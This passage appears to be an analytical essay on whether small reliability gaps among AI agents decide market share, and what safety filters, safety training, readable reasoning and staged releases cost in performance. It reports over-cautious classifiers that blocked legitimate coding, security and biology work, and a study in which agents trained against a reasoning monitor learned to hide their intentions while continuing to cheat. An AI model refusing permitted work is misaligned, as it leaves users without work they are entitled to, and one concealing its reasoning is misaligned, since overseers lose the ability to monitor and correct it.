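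Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, studied whether better models are also more reliable. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks, one with general assistant tasks and one with simulated customer service, using 12 measures of reliability. They ran the same tasks repeatedly, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Accuracy rose steadily over about 18 months of model releases, but reliability improved only modestly. The models usually handled the technical faults well, but rewording a request could still make them perform worse.

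Mistakes caused by sensitivity to wording don't fit the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misreads a request at the start may carry out 200 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Its per-step reliability would look excellent, and improving it slightly would not prevent the mistake.

### What checking adds to the gap

When people have to check every attempt, even a modest gap in how much work agents finish can be hard to offset with a lower price. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (2026) estimates that human checking makes up 45% to 70% of an agent's cost. In the earlier example, where an attempt costs $20 to run and $30 to check, the share is 60%. The post's range comes from a model, not from companies' accounts, and the share will be much lower wherever software can do the checking.

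The next table shows how much the developer of the agent with the 8-hour horizon would have to cut its running price to match the 10-hour agent's cost per success on a 20-hour task. It assumes both agents start at the same price and each attempt takes the same amount of checking.

| Checking as a share of cost | Discount with a constant hazard | Discount with a falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
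| 45% | 53% | 25% |
| 60% | 73% | 35% |
| 70% | 98% | 47% |

With a falling hazard, the weaker agent can stay in the market at a price its developer might be able to afford, but it would have to be almost free if the hazard were constant and checking were expensive. On a 100-hour task with a constant hazard, no discount would be enough at any of these values for checking's share of the cost. With a falling hazard, a 59% discount would be enough if checking made up 45% of the cost, but at 70%, even making the agent free would not be enough.

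The claim that small reliability gaps become larger gaps in finished work therefore holds, but in most varied work the gaps grow much more slowly than pⁿ implies. The claim is strongest for long jobs of one kind in which agents rarely recover from mistakes. The claim that a weaker agent cannot make up the difference by charging less holds only where checking is expensive and tasks are near or beyond the agents' limits. None of these results shows that buyers then choose the same agent.

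A falling hazard helps less when a safety measure can interrupt the agent, because the chance of a wrong block does not fall just because the agent has become familiar with the task. Suppose a 20-hour task has 400 steps, and the monitoring system from the earlier example wrongly ends it at one harmless action in 1,000. Only 67% of attempts would avoid a wrong block, so the success rate of the agent with the 10-hour horizon would drop from 35% to 23%, below the 30% of its rival with the 8-hour horizon. The loss would be smaller if the wrong blocks were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as computer security, because most other tasks would then never trigger one.

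## Do buyers concentrate on the most reliable agent?

A developer whose agent drops from 35% to 23% success on 20-hour tasks loses customers only if buyers notice the drop and care enough to switch. Benchmarks can't show whether they do, but the use and prices of AI models and surveys of companies that deploy agents give some evidence. Knowing what a superstar market looks like in data helps in judging whether this evidence points to one, and the spread of American television provided one of the first direct tests.

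### What television did to entertainers

Before television, radio and film reached national audiences, but even a stage star could perform only to as many people as a local venue held. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2019) puts the average live audience at 1,165 people, while the median early television station could reach about 75,000 households. Stations had to film live and close to their antennas, because recordings looked poor and there was little equipment for sending programmes between cities. As a result, each city with a station had its own television stars for some years.

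A later version of the study, Koenig (2021), compares 722 local labour markets using census records from 1940 to 1970. When a city gained a television station, the share of its entertainers whose pay was in the top 1% of American wages roughly doubled, from 4% to 8%. The estimated gain at slightly lower pay was about half as large, and the true gain may have been zero. Fewer entertainers earned mid-level wages and more earned low ones. The total number of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that received a television signal. People also spent much less on ordinary live entertainment, according to the 2019 version.

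Cities with stations might have produced more high earners anyway, so Koenig compared them with similar places that had no television. The government had ranked places for licences by fixed characteristics such as population, but in 1948 it found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not change in the places that had been next in line. In the cities with stations, doctors, engineers and managers saw no gain like the entertainers'. The local effect disappeared after videotape arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centres.

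This is strong evidence that greater reach can produce superstars, but it doesn't show that a small lead in quality is enough. Koenig had no numerical measure of talent, so he could not say how much better the stars were. About 60% of the later television stars were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig said the effect also depends on Rosen's condition that two mediocre performers cannot replace one very good one.

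### Which AI models businesses used in 2025

If AI models were a superstar market, we would expect the best one to take a growing share of use while middling ones lost customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. The paper measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that sellers charge for.

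The leading developer on OpenRouter changed several times in a year. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens in early 2025, Google passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The largest developer at any time held between a quarter and a half of the market. The ten most used models in December handled about 60% of all tokens, up from about 30% for the same ten in September. In February, none of them had been released.

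Such rapid turnover shows that many buyers try new models quickly, but not that they choose the best one. Grok Code Fast 1, which displaced Anthropic's models as the leader in programming, was fast and cheap, and xAI promoted it through partnerships with coding tools, at least one of which offered it free. Gemini 2.0 Flash was another great success, and it too was well behind the most capable models when Google released it.

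Demirer and colleagues matched the models to their scores on a benchmark index that runs from 0 to 1. At the end of 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming had the highest average score, at 0.51, and those used for translation had the lowest, at 0.32. So even in programming, where long agent tasks are most common, the typical token came from a model that scored well below the best available.

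No model led in all 12 categories of use, but use within a category was often highly concentrated, and more so than in the market as a whole. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, and reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three sellers of equal size. Translation scored close to 8,000, which is what two sellers with shares of 89% and 11% would produce.

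Translation had the most concentrated market, although concentration should be highest where quality matters most if small reliability gaps decide which agents get deployed. Translation also had the lowest average capability, and its users paid only $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Something other than demand for the most capable model must explain the concentration in translation.

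Price alone doesn't explain buyers' choices either. Models whose weights anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, because many companies can host them and compete on price. Yet their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction instead reports that the share stayed below 30%.) Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that buyers distrust open models because of privacy, weak support or unfamiliar brands. If benchmarks do miss differences in reliability, buyers may be paying about ten times as much for a more reliable model.

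These data have large gaps. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and nearly half of recent use was programming. The data also measure tokens, not finished work, so a wordy model counts for more than a concise one. The paper warns against reading its figures as shares of the global market. Every model in it is now at least a year old.

### Why a company can settle on one model when the market doesn't

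The Azure records show that in mid-2025, slightly more than half of companies used only one model in a given month. The share using several had risen from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years, but at most of those companies a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use. Demirer and colleagues think most were experimenting with the others.

The market need not be winner-take-all even if each company strongly favours one model, because companies can favour different models. Suppose ten companies each give 95% of their work to one model and split the rest equally between the other two. If four companies favour model A, three favour B and three favour C, the models get about 40%, 30% and 30% of the market. The concentration index is then about 9,000 for each company's own use and about 3,400 for the market.

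Companies have practical reasons to settle on one model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found, in interviews with 20 teams that had built working agents, that a team's instructions, tests and surrounding software become tuned to a particular model's behaviour. A newer model can break them, so some teams keep the old one running alongside its replacement. Such a company won't switch for a slightly better success rate. It will compare models again when it starts a new project, and the model's developer may then lose the sale if it has fallen behind.

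The Azure figures can't show how often companies split their work between AI developers. During the period studied, OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure, so a company that used one model there might have bought just as much from Anthropic elsewhere.

### Do customers leave when a better model appears?

New releases offer a more direct test. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The same thing happened with Claude 4 Sonnet. When Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend. Anthropic's market share fell because the market had grown, and its existing customers apparently stayed.

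If every buyer had been choosing by success rate, a better Claude should have taken customers from OpenAI and Google. But Demirer and colleagues followed use for only about 20 days after each release, which is too short to capture companies that need months to change supplier. They also had no comparison group of buyers without access to the new model, so other events could have affected the results.

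They also estimated that when several companies host the same open model, a host whose price was 1% higher handled about 1.1% fewer tokens. This response is surprisingly weak given that the models are identical. In the limit-pricing model, where all buyers choose the best combination of capability and price, the cheapest host would handle all the tokens. Hosts do differ in speed, however. Some of the response also came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts.

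This estimate gives a very rough idea of β, the market's sensitivity to performance. If buyers cared only about the running cost of each success, a success rate 1% lower would deter them as much as a price 1% higher, and β would be about 1.1. Buyers who pay for checking also lose the cost of the check when an attempt fails. If checking is 60% of the total cost, as in the earlier example, the same response to price would imply a β of about 2.8. With β between 1.1 and 2.8, the safety measure that lowers step reliability from 99.5% to 99.4% on 200-step tasks would reduce a developer's share from 50% to between 45% and 36%. Buyers might respond much more strongly when choosing between agents over a year than when choosing between hosts from day to day, so a β of 10 remains possible.

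We could learn more about buyers' loyalty from a sudden withdrawal than from a new release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customer records from those weeks would show how many companies moved to another developer, used an older Claude model, or came back after leaving. A quick return would suggest that switching is easy and that buyers preferred the withdrawn models. If many stayed away, either the rival models were good enough or companies feared another withdrawal. The government also had OpenAI limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, which would complicate the comparison.

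### What people prefer when they can't see the name

Loyalty, habit and brand may hide how much buyers value quality. The public website LMArena removes these influences by showing users answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models and asking which answer is better. Caoui (2025) used these votes in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* to estimate what people want from a model. Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores, but among models with equal scores, they liked slower reasoning models less.

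Caoui then estimated how much better off the average user became as models changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Improvements in intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain overall and 71% in coding. Tone, readability and layout accounted for nearly half of the gain in practical advice. Users also differed in which abilities they wanted. A high coding score made a model more attractive for programming and mathematics but less attractive for writing and casual conversation.

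The votes support the claim that quality matters most in technical work, which is where agents are most used. However, the voters were judging single answers they hadn't paid for, and a good answer doesn't show that an agent can finish a 200-step task. The variety in voters' tastes also fits RAND's forecast that leading, cheap and specialised systems can all grow together.

By late 2026, the leading coding agents were similar in quality but not in price. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67 on its index of coding agents, about the same as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 70. GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5. If a three-point lead were enough to win the market, rivals would have little reason to keep selling at these prices.

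Prices also fell quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index at about 15% of the cost per task. A developer whose agent was slightly behind the best in September would have faced a much cheaper competitor of the same quality by November. It might have kept its customers by cutting its price, but only if it could run its agent that cheaply.

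### When is a cheaper, less reliable agent the better purchase?

Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, or roughly $13 less.

If an automatic test can tell good work from bad and a failure does no harm, Ergo costs about $2 per success, compared with about $17 for Opus 5.5. If Ergo's attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt by Opus 5.5, though agents often fail the same task repeatedly. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) advises teams to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human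 review. The table makes this comparison for different review costs, assuming that reviewers catch every failure.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Ergo, cost per success | Opus 5.5, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $17 |
| $10 | $17 | $28 |
| $40 | $63 | $63 |
| $100 | $155 | $134 |

Ergo and Opus 5.5 cost a buyer the same overall when a check costs about $40, or half an hour of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. If failures also do damage, the $40 applies to the cost of a check plus the damage from each failure. A company with good automatic tests should choose Ergo for these tasks, but one whose engineers read every change carefully should often pay ten times as much for Opus 5.5.

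The gap was much wider on Amazon's tests of very long tasks, where Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 60.1%. Opus 5.5 was 2.9 times as likely as Ergo to succeed on these tasks, compared with 1.3 times on the ordinary ones. If Opus 5.5 again costs ten times as much to run, it becomes the better purchase on the very long tasks once the cost of checking and damage exceeds about four times the cost of running Ergo once, compared with about 29 times on the ordinary tasks. These results are the clearest support from current products for the claim that longer tasks make a reliability gap more valuable, although the gap on the ordinary tasks was already large, at 20 percentage points.

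A buyer would still struggle to rank the models. Amazon reports that Ergo beat Opus 5.5 by 74.2% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 was behind Opus 5.5 on Amazon's ordinary software tasks but well ahead on the very long ones. A company that chose its agent based on one of these tests could easily pick the wrong one for its own work.

Success rates don't capture every difference between agents. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Adam Bien describes giving Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same podcast transcript to turn into a summary with links. Both finished the job, Ergo for $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus 5.5 for $1.04. But Opus 5.5 found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien leaned towards Opus 5.5 for this work. One run of each model can't establish which is better, but it illustrates why a buyer might pay more for one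 agent even when both complete the task.

### Does confident guessing cost a model its customers?

A model that gives a wrong answer causes more trouble than one that admits it doesn't know, because someone has to find the mistake. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. Its November article reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but Google's models guessed far less than the other two.

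GPT-6.2 Astra nonetheless ranked second on the firm's general index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5. It also answered more factual questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Whether a buyer should prefer such a model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. The first gives ten more right answers but also about 22 more wrong ones. It is the worse purchase if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

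Users notice problems of this kind. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. A common complaint was that it solves very hard problems but misunderstands what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with and promised to prioritize it. But complaints and guessing rates alone don't show whether buyers moved to Google.

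### What decides whether a company deploys an agent

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed usually tested the most capable models they could get and kept whichever worked best on their own task. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models. Teams described running costs as negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents saved. The other three teams used open models for special reasons, such as a very large volume of work or rules against sharing data. This supports the view that buyers will pay a large premium for the better agent.

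However, most teams that bought a good model did not trust it with long tasks. Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose agents were in use or on trial. Among the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. On tasks that short, a modest discount can make the 99% agent as good a buy as the 99.5% agent. Teams got reliable results mainly by fixing the order of the work in advance, limiting what the agent could change and having experts approve its suggestions.

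Reliability was still their main difficulty. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Interviewed teams also put correct results ahead of security. This weakens the view that safety measures sell agents, but the same teams routinely used protective measures. One let its agent write bug reports but not change any live system, and others made agents work in an isolated test environment first. The teams built these protections themselves, so they had less reason to pay a developer for them.

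The survey ran from late July to late October 2025, and companies may well give newer agents longer tasks. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, mostly in the Americas, and the number of responses varied widely between questions. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation, and 74% of them relied on human checks.

More recent surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that trust can also fall. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either let some agents change live systems based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56% by August, with only 32% already allowing such changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future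 rose from 20% to 42%.

A fall of 19 points in a month is hard to trust. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked for organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of fewer than 120 people. They were self-selected readers and panel members, and VentureBeat did not ask the same people in both months. More of the August group had the final say over purchases, but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and the survey did not establish why.

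It also found that 61% of organisations that test agents and other AI features before release said at least one had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. If a company's own tests miss such failures, it will find it hard to tell which of two similar agents is more reliable, and a developer whose agent is slightly more reliable will struggle to charge more for it.

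Keeping human approval makes a weaker agent safer to use but adds the cost of a review to every attempt. On Amazon's software tasks, a company that spends $80 on each hour-long review would pay about $124 per success with Ergo and $110 with Opus 5.5, despite the tenfold difference in running cost.

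## How much performance do safety measures cost?

The earlier examples assumed a safety measure that lowers an agent's step reliability by a tenth of a percentage point. Losses measured in studies published in 2025 and 2026 range from undetectable to half of a model's reasoning score. The timing of the loss also depends on the measure. A filter can reduce performance at every step, safety training happens once but can leave a lasting weakness, and a staged release delays full deployment.

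### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic screens traffic to its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led to refusals in an extra 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19.

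The 2026 successor checks exchanges in two stages. A probe first screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

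The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues measured. The last column is a calculation that assumes refusals are independent of each other.

| Version of the filter | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Real queries refused | Tasks of 1,000 calls interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 52% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 32% |
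| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 30% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 39% |

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals by its safety filters, from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries. But the older design refused only 0.073% of queries in this comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The final version uses by far the least compute but refuses slightly more than the two before it. That increase hardly matters in chat but could matter for long tasks. The filters guarded different Claude models, so small differences between them may mean little.

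Both costs recur at every call, but only the refusals compound as tasks get longer.

### A 0.05% error rate over 1,000 calls

If a filter wrongly stops a share f of calls, and the stops are independent, the share of n-call tasks it interrupts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.05%, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day gets a false stop about once every 100 days. An agent gets at least one in 5% of its 100-call tasks, 39% of its 1,000-call tasks and 99% of its 10,000-call tasks. The 0.05% includes every flagged query, but some were presumably real requests for dangerous help, so the true rate of false stops on that traffic is lower.

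An interrupted task can still succeed if the agent rewords the blocked call and tries again, or if a second checker overrules the filter. The next table shows how many 1,000-call tasks would still fail if nothing else went wrong.

| Wrongly blocked calls that get through in the end | 1,000-call tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Half | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 5% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.5% |

The filter stops an average of one call for every two tasks, so a second checker would have little to review. Even a human review costing $30 would add $15 to the average task. Anthropic's system already depends on a second stage, which clears more than 99% of the calls its probe flags. If the probe could block calls by itself, it would stop 5.5% of all calls and interrupt about two-thirds of tasks that make only 20 calls.

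The extra work a filter causes also depends on where the agent resumes after a blocked call. Suppose a retried call is no more likely to be blocked than any other. An agent that has to start over after every block then makes about 1,298 calls to finish a 1,000-call task, or 30% more than without the filter. If it saves its work every 100 calls, it makes about 1,026. If it can repeat just the blocked call, the extra work is negligible.

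These differences could determine whether the developer loses many customers. Suppose it starts with half the market, all tasks have 1,000 calls, and market sensitivity is between 1.1 and 2.8, the range estimated from OpenRouter's prices. If every false stop ended the task, the developer's share would fall to between 37% and 20%. If nine in ten blocked calls got through, it would keep 47% to 49% of the market.

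Real false stops, however, are not independent. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that once Anthropic's filter flagged something in a security researcher's session, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and the researcher had to start a new session. Rewording the blocked call would not help an agent in that position.

False stops also cluster by subject. If the 0.05% of calls stopped by mistake all came from the one task in 20 that involves computer security or biology, the filter would stop 1% of the calls in those tasks. That would interrupt nearly all of those tasks, but only 5% of tasks overall. A security company could hardly use the agent, even though most customers would never notice the filter.

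### Interrupted coding and security work

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has much broader filters, covering computer security, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers most flagged requests. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had made the filters over-cautious so that it could release the model quickly.

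A rate per session is hard to apply to agents. The blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that a 5% rate is comfortable for questions and answers but means something different for an eight-hour autonomous job. If the filter stopped 5% of sessions, an average session had 20 requests, and the stops were independent, a job with 1,000 requests would have a 92% chance of triggering the filter at least once.

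*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers, who found that the performance loss depended heavily on the subject. On the overall index of the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

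Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, comes closer to the work that buyers give agents. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. On those it carried out alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Including the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The filters seem to have widened the gap from one point to two, although differences this small may be due to chance. Handing tasks to a weaker model lowered Fable 5's score much less than abandoning them would have.

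Developers have complained about blocked work throughout 2026. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation* (2026) lists cases from Anthropic's coding agent that include installing software on hardware devices, routine system audits and securing one's own program. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but a filter stopped it from making the one-line fix. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to show identification and wait several business days. Such complaints show that filters block legitimate work but not how often, because people seldom write about sessions that went smoothly.

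OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had similar problems. In April its filter sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker security skills, and repeated flags could move a customer's whole account to that model, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) reports that after an update on 9 July, an automated checker mistook ordinary uploads of code to private storage for data theft. A rate of 0.05% per call does not predict the effect of a fault like this, which could stop every task that included such an upload. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. In August it changed how its security-capable models work with the approval system, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026).

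Anthropic's filters first became stricter and only later more precise. The US government made the company withdraw Fable 5 in June, and the model returned in July with a new security classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In a BridgeMind test, the system sent 9 of 12 debugging tasks to the weaker model, and the blogger at rentierdigital.xyz measured a similar rate of 69%. Twelve tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but both results are far above 5%. Anthropic has since tuned its classifiers further, and for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 it also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is.

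### Safety training and reasoning scores

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer pays for this training once, but if it reduces the model's ability to reason, the model may perform worse at every later step.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a large loss of performance in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with either short, fixed refusals or refusals with long explanations. The short refusals cut its harmful answers from 60% of test questions to less than 1%, but its average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. With the long explanations, the average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

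Even the smaller loss would matter in longer tasks. If a task needed three correct answers of this kind in a row and errors were independent, the model would complete it 25% of the time before safety training and 18% afterwards.

The loss varied by model. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only one point on science questions after training with the longer refusals, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training did less damage because the refusals, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled what this model would have produced anyway. The study used a deliberately simple procedure, in which safety training came last and included no reasoning problems. It shows how much careless safety training can reduce performance, but provides little evidence about the losses at leading developers.

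Later methods protect reasoning during the training itself. Some researchers freeze the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each update they calculate the direction of change that would improve safety, gₛ, and the direction that would improve reasoning, gᵣ. If the two conflict, so that their dot product gₛ · gᵣ is negative, they use a corrected safety direction:

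gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) × gᵣ

This removes the part of the safety change that harms reasoning and keeps the rest. The correction is exact only for very small updates, so larger ones can still harm reasoning to some extent.

In their tests, a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.4% on general abilities before safety training and 73.8% afterwards. A model half that size dropped only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That loss would matter to anyone buying a coding agent. The larger model improved slightly on the same test.

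The training also raised a DeepSeek model's refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on harmless prompts that Sun and colleagues had chosen because they resembled harmful ones. The rate would be much lower in ordinary work, where such prompts are far less common. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate on the chosen prompts to 22.3%, but the safety scores published with the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning results match the version that refused 47.7%. The small loss in reasoning and the lower refusal rate may therefore come from different models.

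### Readable reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI system can read it to catch misbehaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI already monitors its internal agents this way. The company tries not to apply strong training pressure directly to the reasoning, so that it stays informative, and reports how easy the reasoning is to monitor when releasing new models.

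OpenAI gives up some possible improvement by holding back on training agents against a monitor that reads their chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring* calls this loss a "monitorability tax". It found that a little of this training made agents more capable and better aligned, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. The tax is hard to measure because it depends on how well a model would have performed after training that the developer chose not to do.

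The cost of longer reasoning is easier to measure. Developers can train a model to reason in fewer tokens, which makes it cheaper to run, but the shorter reasoning may leave out steps that a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its answers. On science questions, the second round of training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The model's performance on mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same or improved.

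Suppose the shortening had cut a model's reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 5,000. Keeping only 80% of the savings would raise that to 6,000, making the reasoning 20% more expensive. If an attempt costs $20 to run and $30 to check, each success would cost at most 8% more. The increase recurs at every step but stays at 8% however long the task is, so a developer could offset it with a modest discount.

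Developers can sometimes shorten a model's reasoning without losing anything a monitor needs. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of shortening the reasoning of three small open models. In most cases, the reasoning became a poorer guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the model's answers became less consistent. But one method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and made it a slightly better guide. Except after very heavy shortening, monitors could still usually detect when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had swayed an answer.

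Other research also suggests that readability and performance do not always conflict. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor as a by-product, although one highly monitorable model in the study became substantially worse at its tasks. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training that rewarded only correct answers made the reasoning harder to follow. A developer that ignores readability may therefore lose it gradually and have to work to restore it later.

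### Approval, restricted access and delay

Human approval adds waiting time at each step that requires it, but few measurements have been published. If an agent needs an hour for a task and stops four times for approvals that take 15 minutes each, the task takes two hours, even if the approver spends only a minute on each decision. The extra hour matters a great deal when a customer is waiting, but little when the job runs overnight. An automated checker can answer immediately, but it brings back false stops, as Codex users found in July.

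Restricting access to a model limits sales while its developer works on safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams and providers of critical software because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, to everyone.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that always released a month late would have an error rate about 21% higher than an otherwise equal rival's. The earlier calculation, which used a seven-month doubling time, gave 10%. If the rival completed 37% of its 200-step tasks, the slower developer would complete 30%. A safety measure that lowered step reliability from 99.5% to 99.4% would cause the same loss. A delay causes a loss this large only if a rival has an equally good model ready. Anthropic also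 earned money during its delay by charging selected customers more than twice the price it later set for Fable 5.

Developers can release a model sooner if they accept less precise safeguards that also block legitimate requests. Waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company instead blocked almost all biology requests at launch, which gave other customers the model sooner but made it less useful to biologists. An update in August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, so Anthropic could lose those customers to a rival unless it gave them special access.

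Anthropic also tried to save time by hiding a filter on requests about building advanced AI models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. After AI researchers objected, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the filter visible.

Some drawbacks of safety measures do not show up in test scores. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to give the model its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. A company with confidential data might refuse to use an agent for the same reason, even if the agent were very reliable.

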